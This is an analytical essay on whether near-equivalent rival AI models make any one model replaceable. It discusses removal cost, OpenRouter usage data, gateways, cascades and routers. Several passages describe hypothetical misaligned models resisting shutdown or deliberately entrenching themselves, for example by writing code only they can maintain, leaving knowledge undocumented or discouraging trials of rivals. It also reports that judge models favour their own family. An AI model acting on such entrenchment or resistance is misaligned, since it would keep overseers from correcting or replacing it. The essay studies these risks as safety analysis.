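# Whether interchangeable AI models prevent any one of them from becoming indispensable

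## The objection and the five claims it rests on

Organisations increasingly rely on AI models to write software, answer customers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies develop the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, and sell access to them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. AI safety researchers worry that such a model could turn out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The obvious remedy is to switch it off, but people may hesitate to switch off a model they depend on, and a misaligned model might even try to make them depend on it. One objection to this worry is that rival models are so alike that people can replace a suspect one instead of doing without it.

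### When switching off costs too much

Discussions of AI shutdown often centre on resistance. A system with a goal will often achieve more of it by continuing to run, which gives it an incentive to stop its operators from shutting it down. Dependence is a separate obstacle that can prevent shutdown even if the system doesn't resist. If a hospital cannot work without a system, its managers may leave the system on even though they have good reason to worry and have the authority and password to shut it down.

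Sourbut, in *Can’t we just unplug it?*, sets dependence among the other things that make shutdown hard. The essay grew out of a meeting at the UK's foreign ministry, where officials asked whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut's answer is a list of six properties, all of them familiar from things other than AI:

- Rapidity: the system gains power faster than people can react, as a flash flood does.
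- Imperceptibility: people do not notice its power, or its harmful ends, until too late.
- Robustness: it has backups and no single point of failure, so that unplugging it is hard work.
- Dependence: people benefit from its continued operation in spite of the harm it does.
- Defence: it can act against those who try to remove it, with anything from weapons to public relations.
- Expansionism: it copies itself or grows, which often brings about the other five.

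Any one of these, if strong enough, can make a system very hard to unplug, so remedying dependence leaves five other ways for that to happen.

Sourbut's examples of dependence include large banks, energy production and telecoms. People call a bank "too big to fail" when its failure would do too much damage to other things they value. The prospect of such damage makes removing a system less attractive, and it gives the people who would be harmed a reason to fight removal. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" is that intends to unplug the system. The question matters because the people who would lose from removing a model are often not the people it endangers. A firm that gives up a misaligned model bears the whole loss, but if the model's harm spreads across society, the firm suffers only a small part of it. The firm may then keep a model that everyone together would be better off without.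 Sourbut expects dependence to cause trouble sooner than the other properties, with emotional attachment perhaps mattering as much as economic need.

Such dependence could grow without anyone planning it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies handing decisions to AI because refusing would put them at a disadvantage, then needing still more AI to keep up with the pace, until essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes economies, cultures and states drifting away from human interests in a similar way, and stresses that this could happen without AI systems scheming to cause it. Both accounts concern AI in general, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that one particular system might be hard to replace because it may hold vast amounts of tacit knowledge that nobody has written down.

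A system is entrenched when removing it would be very disruptive. The entrenchment is deliberate if the system acted to bring it about. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicted that especially savvy agents would "enmesh themselves in essential functions" such as power grids, financial systems or users' personal lives, and so become harder to deactivate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which collects experts' predictions, describes a narrower route, in which an AI might make itself indispensable to the few people who influence decisions about shutting AI systems down. A model may also become entrenched through its maker's efforts alone, because, as Sourbut observes, developers who compete for market share have an incentive to build products that customers depend on.

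Good behaviour by the AI would not remove the problem either. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores making an AI's own shutdown its top objective, with useful work second. In one scenario it considers, a very powerful AI fails to shut itself down for a long time, while people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then it succeeds. Those people lose just as much as they would if someone had shut down an AI that resisted.

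### The objection at its strongest

Several companies now offer models of nearly equal ability behind similar interfaces. People may depend on AI more each year, but no single model is the only source of the work they depend on. If evidence emerges against one model, its users can switch to a rival with a few days' trouble and a small loss of quality. A model that tries to become indispensable is therefore wasting its effort, since a competitor can soon do whatever it does for its users. Easy replacement also means people need less evidence before they act. No hospital would shut down its only records system on a suspicion, though a suspicion may be enough to make a customer switch between two equivalent suppliers. Users would so be likely to drop misaligned models long before anyone had proof against them.

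No published work seems to make this argument from start to finish, and the version above combines claims about the AI market with claims about competition between AIs. On the market side, Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* describes models as largely undifferentiated and switching costs as minimal. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* reports that the head of the software company Intuit has called large language models commodities. *Could a company overpower nations?*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes ChatGPT and Claude as "fairly interchangeable" and estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capability over the last couple of years.

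The theoretical side comes from Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, which models humans and AI as two parties bargaining over resources, each guaranteed only what it would get if they failed to agree. If the AI does not care about people, they stay as well off as they were before AI only while it depends on something they supply or they can impose losses on it that are large relative to what it can produce. Mohseni then assumes that the AI population contains variants, and that those which keep more resources for themselves spread at the expense of the rest. Under that assumption, alignment lasts only as long as misaligned variants are reliably sanctioned. A sanction is any loss that someone imposes on such a variant, and Mohseni counts customers who leave it as a source of sanctions, along with monitors and developers who retire it.

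If AIs were easy to replace, customers could easily apply that sanction. In Mohseni's analysis, competition among AIs also raises the human share, though copies of one model, or AIs that one developer runs, may bargain as a single party. This matters for the objection because a customer who switches between AIs that bargain together has not moved to a competitor.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has made the closest thing to a safety recommendation along these lines. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports seven principles he set out for companies, including that no important outcome should depend on only one model. In June 2026 he had proposed a related test, quoted in Free Press Journal's *You can never offload human learning*: a company that swaps one general-purpose model for another should keep the "company veteran"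 expertise built up in its own systems. These recommendations don't show that companies follow them. Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket, a publication on competition and market power, thinks the advice is worth taking but warns that a company that switches may still have to retest its software and rebuild parts of it, because models differ in their formats and behaviour. A company that follows the advice may also come to depend more on the cloud platform beneath the models, and Microsoft sells such a platform.

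### Removal cost

Substitutability is the degree to which another model can take over a model's work, at what cost and how soon. It affects safety by way of removal cost: everything that people lose by switching a system off, given the best replacement available. Where a substitute exists, removal cost has three parts:

*removal cost = switching cost + value lost during the change + lasting shortfall of the replacement*

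Switching cost is the one-off effort and money needed to move the work. The value lost during the change is the value of work left undone or done badly until the replacement runs properly. The lasting shortfall is how much worse the replacement does the job from then on, added up over the time people would have kept the old model. If there is no substitute, removal cost is the whole value of the system over that time.

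Suppose a model does work worth $1 million a month to a company. With no substitute, removing the model would cost the company $12 million over a year. Now suppose a rival model can do the work 95% as well, but switching to it costs $200,000 and stops the work for a month. The company would lose the $200,000, then $1 million during the stoppage, then $50,000 in each of the remaining eleven months. The total is $1.75 million, about 15% of the cost without a substitute. More than half of it comes from the stoppage, so this company would gain more from having the rival ready to take over at once than from finding a rival that matched the old model perfectly.

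People remove a system when the harm they expect from keeping it exceeds its removal cost. The objection is, in effect, that all three parts of that cost are small, so even a modest expected harm would lead people to remove the system.

But people have to expect the harm, because a model nobody suspects stays in place however easy it would be to remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists six factors that shape people's capacity to intervene against a dangerous AI process: whether they can locate the process, observe what it does, exercise real authority over it and isolate its parts, how far important functions depend on the system, and whether an independent fallback exists. A rival model helps with only the last two. It can help a good deal there, since the paper describes organisations that keep legal authority and physical access to a system but find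 it increasingly hard to intervene because they lack a workable alternative.

### What people would replace

"Replacing the model" can mean anything from restarting a program to giving up a technology. Five levels need separate treatment.

| What people remove | What could take its place |
|---|---|
| A running copy: one instance of a model at work on some task | Another copy of the same model |
| A model version | An earlier or later version from the same developer, or a rival's model |
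| A model family: successive and sibling models that share methods, data or ancestry, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini | A family from another developer |
| A provider: the company that develops a model or sells access to it | Another provider, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run |
| AI as a whole | People and older software |

Replacement generally gets harder from the top of the table to the bottom, but it also tends to become more valuable as a safety measure, which is a problem for the objection. A fresh copy of a misaligned model is the easiest replacement to obtain, and it has the same fault as the old one. A model from an unrelated developer is more likely to be free of that fault, though it is harder to switch to.

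The levels also show that the objection is about individual models, while the worry is about AI as a whole. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense damage. Someone can accept this comparison in full and still believe that every single model is replaceable, just as a country that cannot do without electricity can close any one of its power stations. Easy exchange between models also does not reduce dependence on AI in general, since each exchange replaces one AI with another.

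### The five claims

The objection holds for a given system only if five claims are true of it:

1. Other models can do the work.
2. Moving the work to them is cheap and quick.
3. There is room for everyone to move at once.
4. Replacing the model ends its influence.
5. The AI cannot itself make replacement harder.

If no other model can do the work, removing the system means losing its whole value, and the objection fails for that work. If rivals can do the work somewhat less well, the lasting shortfall is larger, which only weakens the objection. Whether rivals are good enough can change over time. Planned Obsolescence warns that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability, and people might then have no other system good enough to protect them from the leader's.

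If switching models is slow or expensive, the objection is usually weaker but not defeated. People will tolerate more harm before they switch, though preparation can reduce how much. The exception is a service whose interruption would kill people. The loss during the switch may then come close to the whole value of the system, and a substitute that takes a month to install is of little use.

Even if one customer can switch models, all customers may not be able to switch at once. According to a Menlo Ventures analysis cited by Brookings, the three largest providers held almost 90% of the $37 billion enterprise market by the end of 2025, with Anthropic alone holding 40%. If all the customers of a provider that size had to leave together, its rivals would need to take on a lot of extra work at short notice. A shortage of capacity could protect a widely used model from a general recall, which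 is the case that matters most for safety, though it wouldn't stop one suspicious customer from leaving. The objection holds in a weaker form if hospitals and other essential users can switch first while the rest wait, but it fails for as long as the shortage leaves essential users without a replacement.

The objection depends on the claim that replacing a model ends its influence, whatever switching costs. But the model family or the provider may be what is entrenched, in which case a new version takes over the old one's position. The replacement may also share the fault, so that the expected harm continues and the money spent on switching is wasted. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore require a fallback to be sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to address. They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, since other instances may keep running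 and people or other software may already have acted on the model's output.

Evidence about ability, price and capacity mostly shows how hard it is to replace a model that isn't trying to prevent its replacement. Deliberate entrenchment would change those facts. A model with access to an organisation's code, records and staff might write software that only it handles well, leave important knowledge out of the documentation, or advise against paying for trials of a rival. Other AIs might expose or copy this behaviour. If replacement slowly becomes harder and nobody notices, the objection will stop being true of a system it once applied to. If the organisation regularly rehearses the switch, its staff can see replacement getting harder and act while removal is still feasible. In that case, the model's efforts weaken the objection but don't defeat it.

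## Can other models do the same work?

Whether models are interchangeable depends on the task. Two models may be equally good at summarising a meeting while only one can find a subtle flaw in an operating system. To judge whether a model is replaceable, a reader has to specify the task and the lowest acceptable quality, then count the other models that meet that standard. If none do, the model's users have no substitute for that task, however many models are on the market.

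An overall ranking doesn't show how many models can do a particular task, because it averages scores from many different tests. The tenth-ranked model may be good enough for a task that the second-ranked model is unsuitable for. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with its rivals at its release in July 2026. Kimi K3 ranked third on a composite index of tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but it produced text at less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5. The slower speed would hardly matter to a company that writes reports overnight, but it could rule the model out for live conversation. Taboga also points out that banks, healthcare providers and public bodies need audit trails, control over where their data is stored and a supplier they can hold liable. A file of model parameters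 includes none of these, so it doesn't qualify as a substitute for such organizations until someone builds a service around it.

Most of the evidence comes from buyers' choices, which are an imperfect guide to what models can do. A customer may stay with a model because no other model can do the work, or just because it has no reason to switch.

### What happens when a new model arrives

Much of this research uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through one API. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) notes that a buyer there can change models by editing one short piece of text. OpenRouter also publishes how many tokens each model processes. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that companies use to measure and price model use.

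OpenRouter's data leave out large enterprises with negotiated contracts and model developers' own consumer products, such as the ChatGPT app. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies and that programming makes up about half of recent use. These buyers can switch models more easily than most. Zhang and colleagues expect enterprises that have tested a model inside their own systems to switch more slowly, so the OpenRouter results show how replaceable models are when switching is relatively easy.

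If models were interchangeable, a better or cheaper one should draw customers from all its rivals. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for this effect in daily usage figures for 249 models between January and April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as use of the new model rose, but competitors such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek showed no obvious change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, none of the comparison models lost demand, and the new model seemed to bring new use to the marketplace. Fradkin concluded that buyers treat models as different products. Three releases are a small sample, and other events in the same weeks could have hidden some switching. Demirer and colleagues later replaced this analysis with a larger one and found the same pattern when Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash came out.

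Over a longer period rivals matter much more. Zhang and colleagues followed 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026, counting a version as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth of those available at its release. Twelve weeks after its launch period, the typical frontier version had lost half its share of OpenRouter revenue, and after a year it had about 4% of its initial share left. Four fifths of the loss went to newer models from other companies, and between a tenth and a third went to the developer's own newer models, depending on how the calculation treats models from the same company. This is compatible with what Fradkin saw: a new Claude quickly replaces the old one, but over its life a leading model also faces dozens of comparable releases from competitors, each of which may take a little of its share.

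The four-fifths figure depends on assuming that models more than six months old keep a constant appeal. Other cutoffs mostly give between 76% and 90%, though a one-year cutoff gives 53%. A falling share also doesn't mean that customers abandoned the old model. Revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had near the start. However, the loss of share occurred within individual applications, so the same customers were spending a larger share of their money on newer models. This is good evidence that rivals can win new work, but weaker evidence that they can take over everything an older model already does.

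### Some tasks need the best model more than others

How quickly buyers switch models varies by task, as does the ability of the models they choose. The table gives estimates of both. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis index in late 2025, when the best available model scored above 0.7.

| Use | Time for a frontier model's share to halve (Zhang and colleagues) | Average score of the models used (Demirer and colleagues) |
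|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks | 0.51 |
| Science | 15 weeks | 0.47 |
| Trivia | 37 weeks | 0.37 |
| Translation | No decline found | 0.32 |

Programmers move quickly to better models because a small gain in ability can decide whether a program works. Translators mostly use models far less capable than the best and have little reason to change. They also keep adopting a new model for most of its first year, which hides some of the later decline in its use. So a model can keep its users for a long time in a field where many others could do the work, but lose them within weeks where few could.

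Market share can similarly make a replaceable model look indispensable. Translation was the most concentrated use that Demirer and colleagues examined, at nearly 8,000 on an index where 10,000 means a single supplier. But the models people used for it had low scores, which suggests that many others could have done the job.

Across all uses, about 90% of tokens in December 2025 came from models scoring roughly 0.6 or less. Customers could have switched to the best model with a one-line change, but they decided a weaker one was good enough. This is probably the strongest evidence that other models can do the work, because it covers most work by volume.

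The leaders also change often. The ten most used models of December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, and none of them had existed that February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. The 2026 journal version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, again reports frequent turnover and no single model that leads in every use.

### Why buyers pay more for an equal score

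Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, still handled most of the tokens throughout 2025. If two products were truly equivalent, few customers would pay ten times as much for one of them.

The study offers two explanations. The tests may miss differences that matter in use, which would mean there are fewer real substitutes than the scores suggest. Or buyers may distrust open-weight models because of their brand, privacy concerns or lack of customer support. Some of that distrust may be mistaken, in which case substitutes exist but go unused. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for the objection.

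In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) used cross-elasticity to measure how strongly open and closed models compete. Cross-elasticity is the percentage by which demand for one product rises when the price of another rises by 1%. Because individual models' prices rarely change, Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one provider's flagship models, and followed them for 27 weeks up to February 2026. The average cross-elasticity was 0.126 between products of the same kind (both open or both closed) and 0.008 between an open product and a closed one. At these averages, a 10% rise in the price of a closed product would raise demand for another closed product by about 1.3% and demand for an open one by less than 0.1%.

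The gap between those figures is large, but its size is uncertain. Lisk had to assume what share of the wider market lay outside OpenRouter, and the estimates became unstable when the assumed share was well over half. More importantly for the objection, a price rise is a mild reason to leave. A company that ignores a 10% increase might still move within a week if it learned that the model was sabotaging its code. Studies of prices therefore probably understate how many customers could change models if they had to.

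They do suggest that users of a closed model would mostly look for another closed model, and few companies make those. Demirer and colleagues counted 651 models on OpenRouter by December 2025, but only ten developers of closed ones. A buyer who will accept only a closed model near the top of the range may have very few substitutes.

### The first model to solve a problem

Some users stay with a model long after others have moved on. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. It grouped users by the month they first used a model and tracked how many kept using it. Most groups shrank quickly. But about 40% of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later, a much higher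 proportion than in the groups that joined afterwards.

The researchers suggest that these models were the first to solve a problem the early users had been working on, so the users built their systems around them and stopped looking. They call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and they couldn't see which problems the models had solved because they had no access to the text of the requests. Even in these loyal groups, about 60% of users had left by the fifth month.

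If the explanation is right, these users had no substitute when they started. Five months later, a competitor may well have been able to do the same work, and the effort of moving may have kept them in place. The distinction matters because a lack of alternatives ends when rivals improve, whereas the effort of moving may grow as a company builds more around the model. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and then returned a month or more later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had tried the alternatives and found them worse for their work.

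### Using several models is not the same as having a substitute

Surveys give the impression that customers move freely between models. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked people in late 2025 which AI chat assistants they had used in the previous six months. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two. Average satisfaction was almost identical for Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, at about 3.8 out of 5. However, the researchers recruited largely through technology forums on Reddit, and most respondents used AI every day, so they had probably tried more assistants than the average person.

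*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) describes a survey of 100 executives at large companies for Andreessen Horowitz. In the survey, 81% of the companies were testing or using models from three or more families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. The respondents were not a random sample, and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI.

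Records of actual use, however, show heavy reliance on single models. Demirer and colleagues studied data from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service whose customers are more established than OpenRouter's. In any given month up to mid-2025, more than half of the firms there used only one model, and most of the others gave over 90% of their work to one. The researchers inferred that firms were experimenting with a second model rather than relying on it. Azure offered a limited range of models at the time, which may have reduced the use of multiple models, but the pattern is similar on OpenRouter, which has almost every model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data.

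The surveys and the records measure different things. A company counts as a user of three families if one team runs one of them every day and two other teams are trying out the others. Companies also tend to add a provider without dropping the old one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams had changed provider in the past year.

Even when a company regularly uses several models, they may not be substitutes for one another. In Andreessen Horowitz's previous survey (a16z, 2025), enterprises bought from several vendors mainly because the models were good at different things, and less to avoid being tied to one vendor. By 2026, according to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. A company that uses OpenAI for support and Anthropic for code may have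 no backup for either job.

Such a company is still better placed than one with a single supplier, because it already has a contract, an account and some experience with the model it would turn to. But the number of models a company uses is a poor measure of whether it could remove one of them. To judge that, the company needs to know whether a second model has done the same task, on the company's own material, to the standard it requires.

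### Open-weight models take a larger share

The number of capable alternatives has grown quickly, and open-weight models account for much of the growth. Taboga cites a study in which closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. Taboga's own estimates cover only the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose share of tokens fell from 62% in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July.

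Taboga notes that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The remaining 77% in July includes closed models from smaller companies. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of open-weight models reached 45% in August 2025, then fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for programming. Token counts are also a poor measure of the work's value, because a cheap translation and an expensive legal analysis may use the same number.

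Use of the four companies' closed models grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, but the rest of the market grew even faster. Open-weight models now do a very large amount of work for customers who could have chosen any model on the marketplace, so they are clearly good enough for those customers and tasks.

### When only the leader will do

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, though by less than they did. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The gap can be wider for particular skills, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch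 AI estimated it at six to seven months in October.

A gap of three months means that the best open-weight model can do roughly what the best closed model could do three months ago. If people lost every leading closed model at once, they would return to about the quality they had at the start of September. A company whose invoices the September models could already handle would lose nothing. Work that only became possible in the past three months would suffer until open-weight models caught up. Losing only one closed model would usually do less harm, because its closed rivals would remain.

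This reasoning applies to tasks with a fixed standard. Processing an invoice does not get harder when a better model comes out. But for some tasks, the standard rises with the best model available. A bank defending its network needs to keep up with the attackers' models, and a trading firm needs to outdo its competitors. For these tasks, a model that is six months behind may no longer be enough, even though it can do everything it did before. Customers with such tasks always need a model at or near the front, although which model that is may change several times a year.

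A bank would also be reluctant to give up the best model on its own. If it stopped using the model on a suspicion while criminals kept using it, the bank would be easier to attack. The loss from removing a model therefore depends on what others do, and a small difference in ability between two models could lead to large losses.

Developers have also kept some of their strongest models off general sale, which leaves fewer substitutes than the published research might suggest. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. An organisation that relied on it for that work would have struggled to buy an equivalent. The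 same could be true of a developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research.

These exceptions cover a small part of all AI use, but they matter more to the objection because a more capable misaligned model can generally do more damage, and the most capable model has the fewest equals. Its advantage currently tends to disappear within months, though Planned Obsolescence warns that this could change if AI greatly sped up AI research.

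## How gateways and routers move work between models

A capable rival can replace a model only if people can get the work to it. The claim that this takes one line of code holds when an application sends its requests to a gateway instead of directly to a model's developer. A gateway is software that passes requests on to model providers and enforces the organisation's rules. PYMNTS's *Stripe Finalizes $7 Billion Deal for AI Firm OpenRouter* explains that OpenRouter gives its customers a single connection of this kind.

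### One request from start to finish

Suppose an online shop uses AI to draft replies to its customers. When a customer asks for a refund, the request takes this path:

1. The application sends the gateway the name of a model, the conversation so far and a description of any tools the model may use.
2. The gateway checks that the application has permission to use the model and is within its budget.
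3. If the application has left the choice of model open, a router chooses one.
4. The gateway rewrites the request in the format the provider expects and adds the shop's key for that provider.
5. The provider runs the model and returns its answer.
6. The gateway converts the answer to the application's format, records the cost and passes the answer on.

To use another developer's model, the shop's programmers change the name in step 1, and the gateway handles the differences. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reports using a DeepSeek model through a routing service in under 30 seconds. The model usually keeps no memory between requests, so the application sends the whole conversation each time. A different model can therefore answer the customer's next message using the same information.

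Translation is easier because much of the industry has adopted the format of OpenAI's API. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 companies that host open-weight models. For a given model, an average of 12.2 hosts accepted OpenAI's format, but only 3.6 accepted Anthropic's. An application written for Anthropic's format has fewer hosts to move to unless a gateway translates for it.

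### Tools and automatic fallback

Many applications also let the model use tools, such as a search engine or the shop's order database. A common way to connect them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and other developers later adopted. An MCP server is a program that lists the tools it offers and the inputs each one needs. The harness, the code around the model that controls its tools, gives the model this list. When the model outputs a request for a customer's order history, the harness sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. If 10 applications each use the same 20 tools, they could need 200 connectors without a standard, but only 30 with MCP, one for each application and each tool.

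An MCP server can handle a request without identifying the model that sent it, so the connections still work when the model changes. But the new model may choose different tools or fill in their inputs differently, and MCP doesn't prevent that.

Gateways can also switch models automatically. An administrator lists several models in order of preference. If the first returns an error or takes too long, the gateway sends the same request to the second. This only works if the gateway can detect the failure, and Li and colleagues found hosts that reported success but returned an empty answer or an error message.

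Automatic fallback protects against outages but not against misalignment, because the gateway won't switch away from a misaligned model that replies promptly. A person has to suspect the model first, and then an administrator can block it for every application that uses the gateway. For example, *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes a portal that gives more than 200,000 JPMorgan employees access to AI, which the bank built so that it could move between outside models. But a block doesn't affect anyone who bypasses the gateway. The same paper cites a case in which $120,000 in yearly AI spending appeared on no provider's dashboard because employees had paid with their own cards.

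### How a cascade works

Routers became popular mainly because they save money, and they do so by keeping easy requests away from expensive models. One way is a cascade:

1. A cheap model answers the request.
2. A scorer, usually another model, judges the answer.
3. If the score is high enough, the user gets the cheap model's answer.
4. If it isn't, the router sends the request to a stronger model.

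Suppose the cheap model costs $0.001 per request, the strong one costs $0.02, and the scorer accepts 70% of the cheap answers. Every request incurs the cost of the cheap model, and 30% also incur the cost of the strong one:

*average cost = 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = $0.007*

The cascade costs 65% less than always using the strong model, before adding the cost of the scorer. At these prices, it saves money as long as the scorer accepts more than 5% of the cheaper model's answers. But users whose requests go to the strong model have to wait for both models.

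FrugalGPT, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, made the method well known. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, FrugalGPT cut costs by up to 98% while matching the quality of the best model.

A cascade changes how much an organisation loses by removing a model. If the organisation in the example removes the cheap model, it can send everything to the strong one, at nearly three times the cost, until it finds another cheap model. If it removes the strong model, 70% of requests are unaffected. The other 30% are the requests the cheap model handled badly, so the fewest other models can handle them and they are the hardest to move.

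### When the scorer favours its own family

FrugalGPT used a small model trained for scoring, but a cascade can also use a general-purpose model as a judge. Such judges may be biased. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it scored that writing above text that people considered equally good. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave higher scores to other models from their own families.

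These experiments did not test routers, and newer judges may behave differently, but the same bias in a scorer could make a replacement model look worse than it is. Suppose two cheap models, A and B, each answer 70% of requests well enough, and A belongs to the same family as the scorer. If the scorer accepts 80% of A's answers and 60% of B's, the cascade costs an average of $0.005 per request with A and $0.009 with B. The company would conclude that switching from A to B nearly doubles its costs, although the two models are equally good. Part of the apparent saving from using A would come from sending poor answers to customers. The company could discover the bias by having people grade a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

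### How a learned router works

A learned router chooses a model before any model has answered. RouteLLM, a system from 2024, shows how this works with one strong and one weak model:

1. Researchers collect many examples in which people compared answers from different models.
2. They train a small model to predict, from the request alone, how likely the strong model is to give the better answer.
3. The operator sets a threshold for that probability.
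4. The router sends a request to the strong model if the prediction is above the threshold, and otherwise to the weak one.

A higher threshold saves more money but lets through more weak answers. With the prices above, a learned router that sent 70% of requests to the cheap model would cost an average of $0.0067, slightly less than the cascade. No user would have to wait for two models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that RouteLLM cut costs by 85% on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, and by 45% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

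Learned routers make it harder to replace a model. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) describes "model lock-in", in which operators have to retrain a router whenever they change the set of models it chooses from. Researchers are developing routers that avoid this. In an emergency, an operator could still remove a suspect model at once and send its requests to a single substitute. The work could continue, though the operator would lose some of the router's savings until the router learned what the substitute was good at.

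### How far routers fall short

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten routing methods, using 33 models and 21 sets of test questions. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores:

| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| The same model every time, the best of the 33 | 68.0 |
| By the best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each set of questions, known in hindsight | 73.1 |
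| A model that answers correctly, whenever there is one | 91.6 |

*LLMRouterBench* found that the best router scored about four points higher than the best single model, a sixth of the gain from always choosing the best model for each query. Another router, RouterDC, scored only 61.3, lower than the best single model. Several recent methods, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

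*The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that many of them, including very simple ones, reached about the same ceiling. The routers learned which models were generally stronger but were poor at predicting which would succeed on a particular hard question. More training data, larger networks and further training raised accuracy by only 1.24 percentage points on average. The researchers suspect that a request often doesn't contain enough information to predict which model will fail, and that routers may need to use a first attempt at an answer.

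Perfect choice is also a somewhat unfair standard because it counts lucky guesses. If 33 models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, but no router could predict which one. *The Capability Frontier* criticises an earlier estimate of the best possible router for a related statistical bias. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than 20 points.

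Even so, the gap suggests that models fail on different questions. Two models with the same average score can make different mistakes, so an organisation that replaces one with the other may see no change in overall quality but have errors in places it no longer checks.

### Separate requests are easy to move

OpenRouter's growth shows that routing works on a very large scale. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's traffic rose from 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. By August, it was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day across over 400 models (OpenRouter, 2026). This is good evidence that different models can share a stream of separate requests.

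The ability to switch models through a gateway is weaker evidence that they are interchangeable when an organisation hasn't tested them. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, originally built its product on OpenAI's models alone. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, it added models from Anthropic and Google in 2025, after seven models beat its original system in tests on legal work. Harvey now routes tasks among the three developers' models. A company that skips such tests can still use its gateway to send work to a new model within seconds, but it then learns from its customers whether the model can do the work.

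A model that works in tests at one host may not work at another. Li and colleagues found that the same open-weight model varied across hosts in speed, error reporting and the amount of text it could take in at once. A long contract may exceed a host's text limit, however good the model is. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, others to nearly 5%. With hosts chosen automatically, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 90% faster on average than on its developer's own service. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, the routing service that supplied the data. The researchers did not compare the quality of answers, and they warn that a host may have altered a model without changing its name.

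### Agents are harder to move

An agent may work on a task for hours, reading files, running programs and building on its earlier results. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) explains that a router for a single request chooses a model once, before the model starts, whereas a router for an agent must keep deciding whether to hand the task to a stronger model. If the router switches too late, the stronger model may be unable to recover from the weaker one's mistakes.

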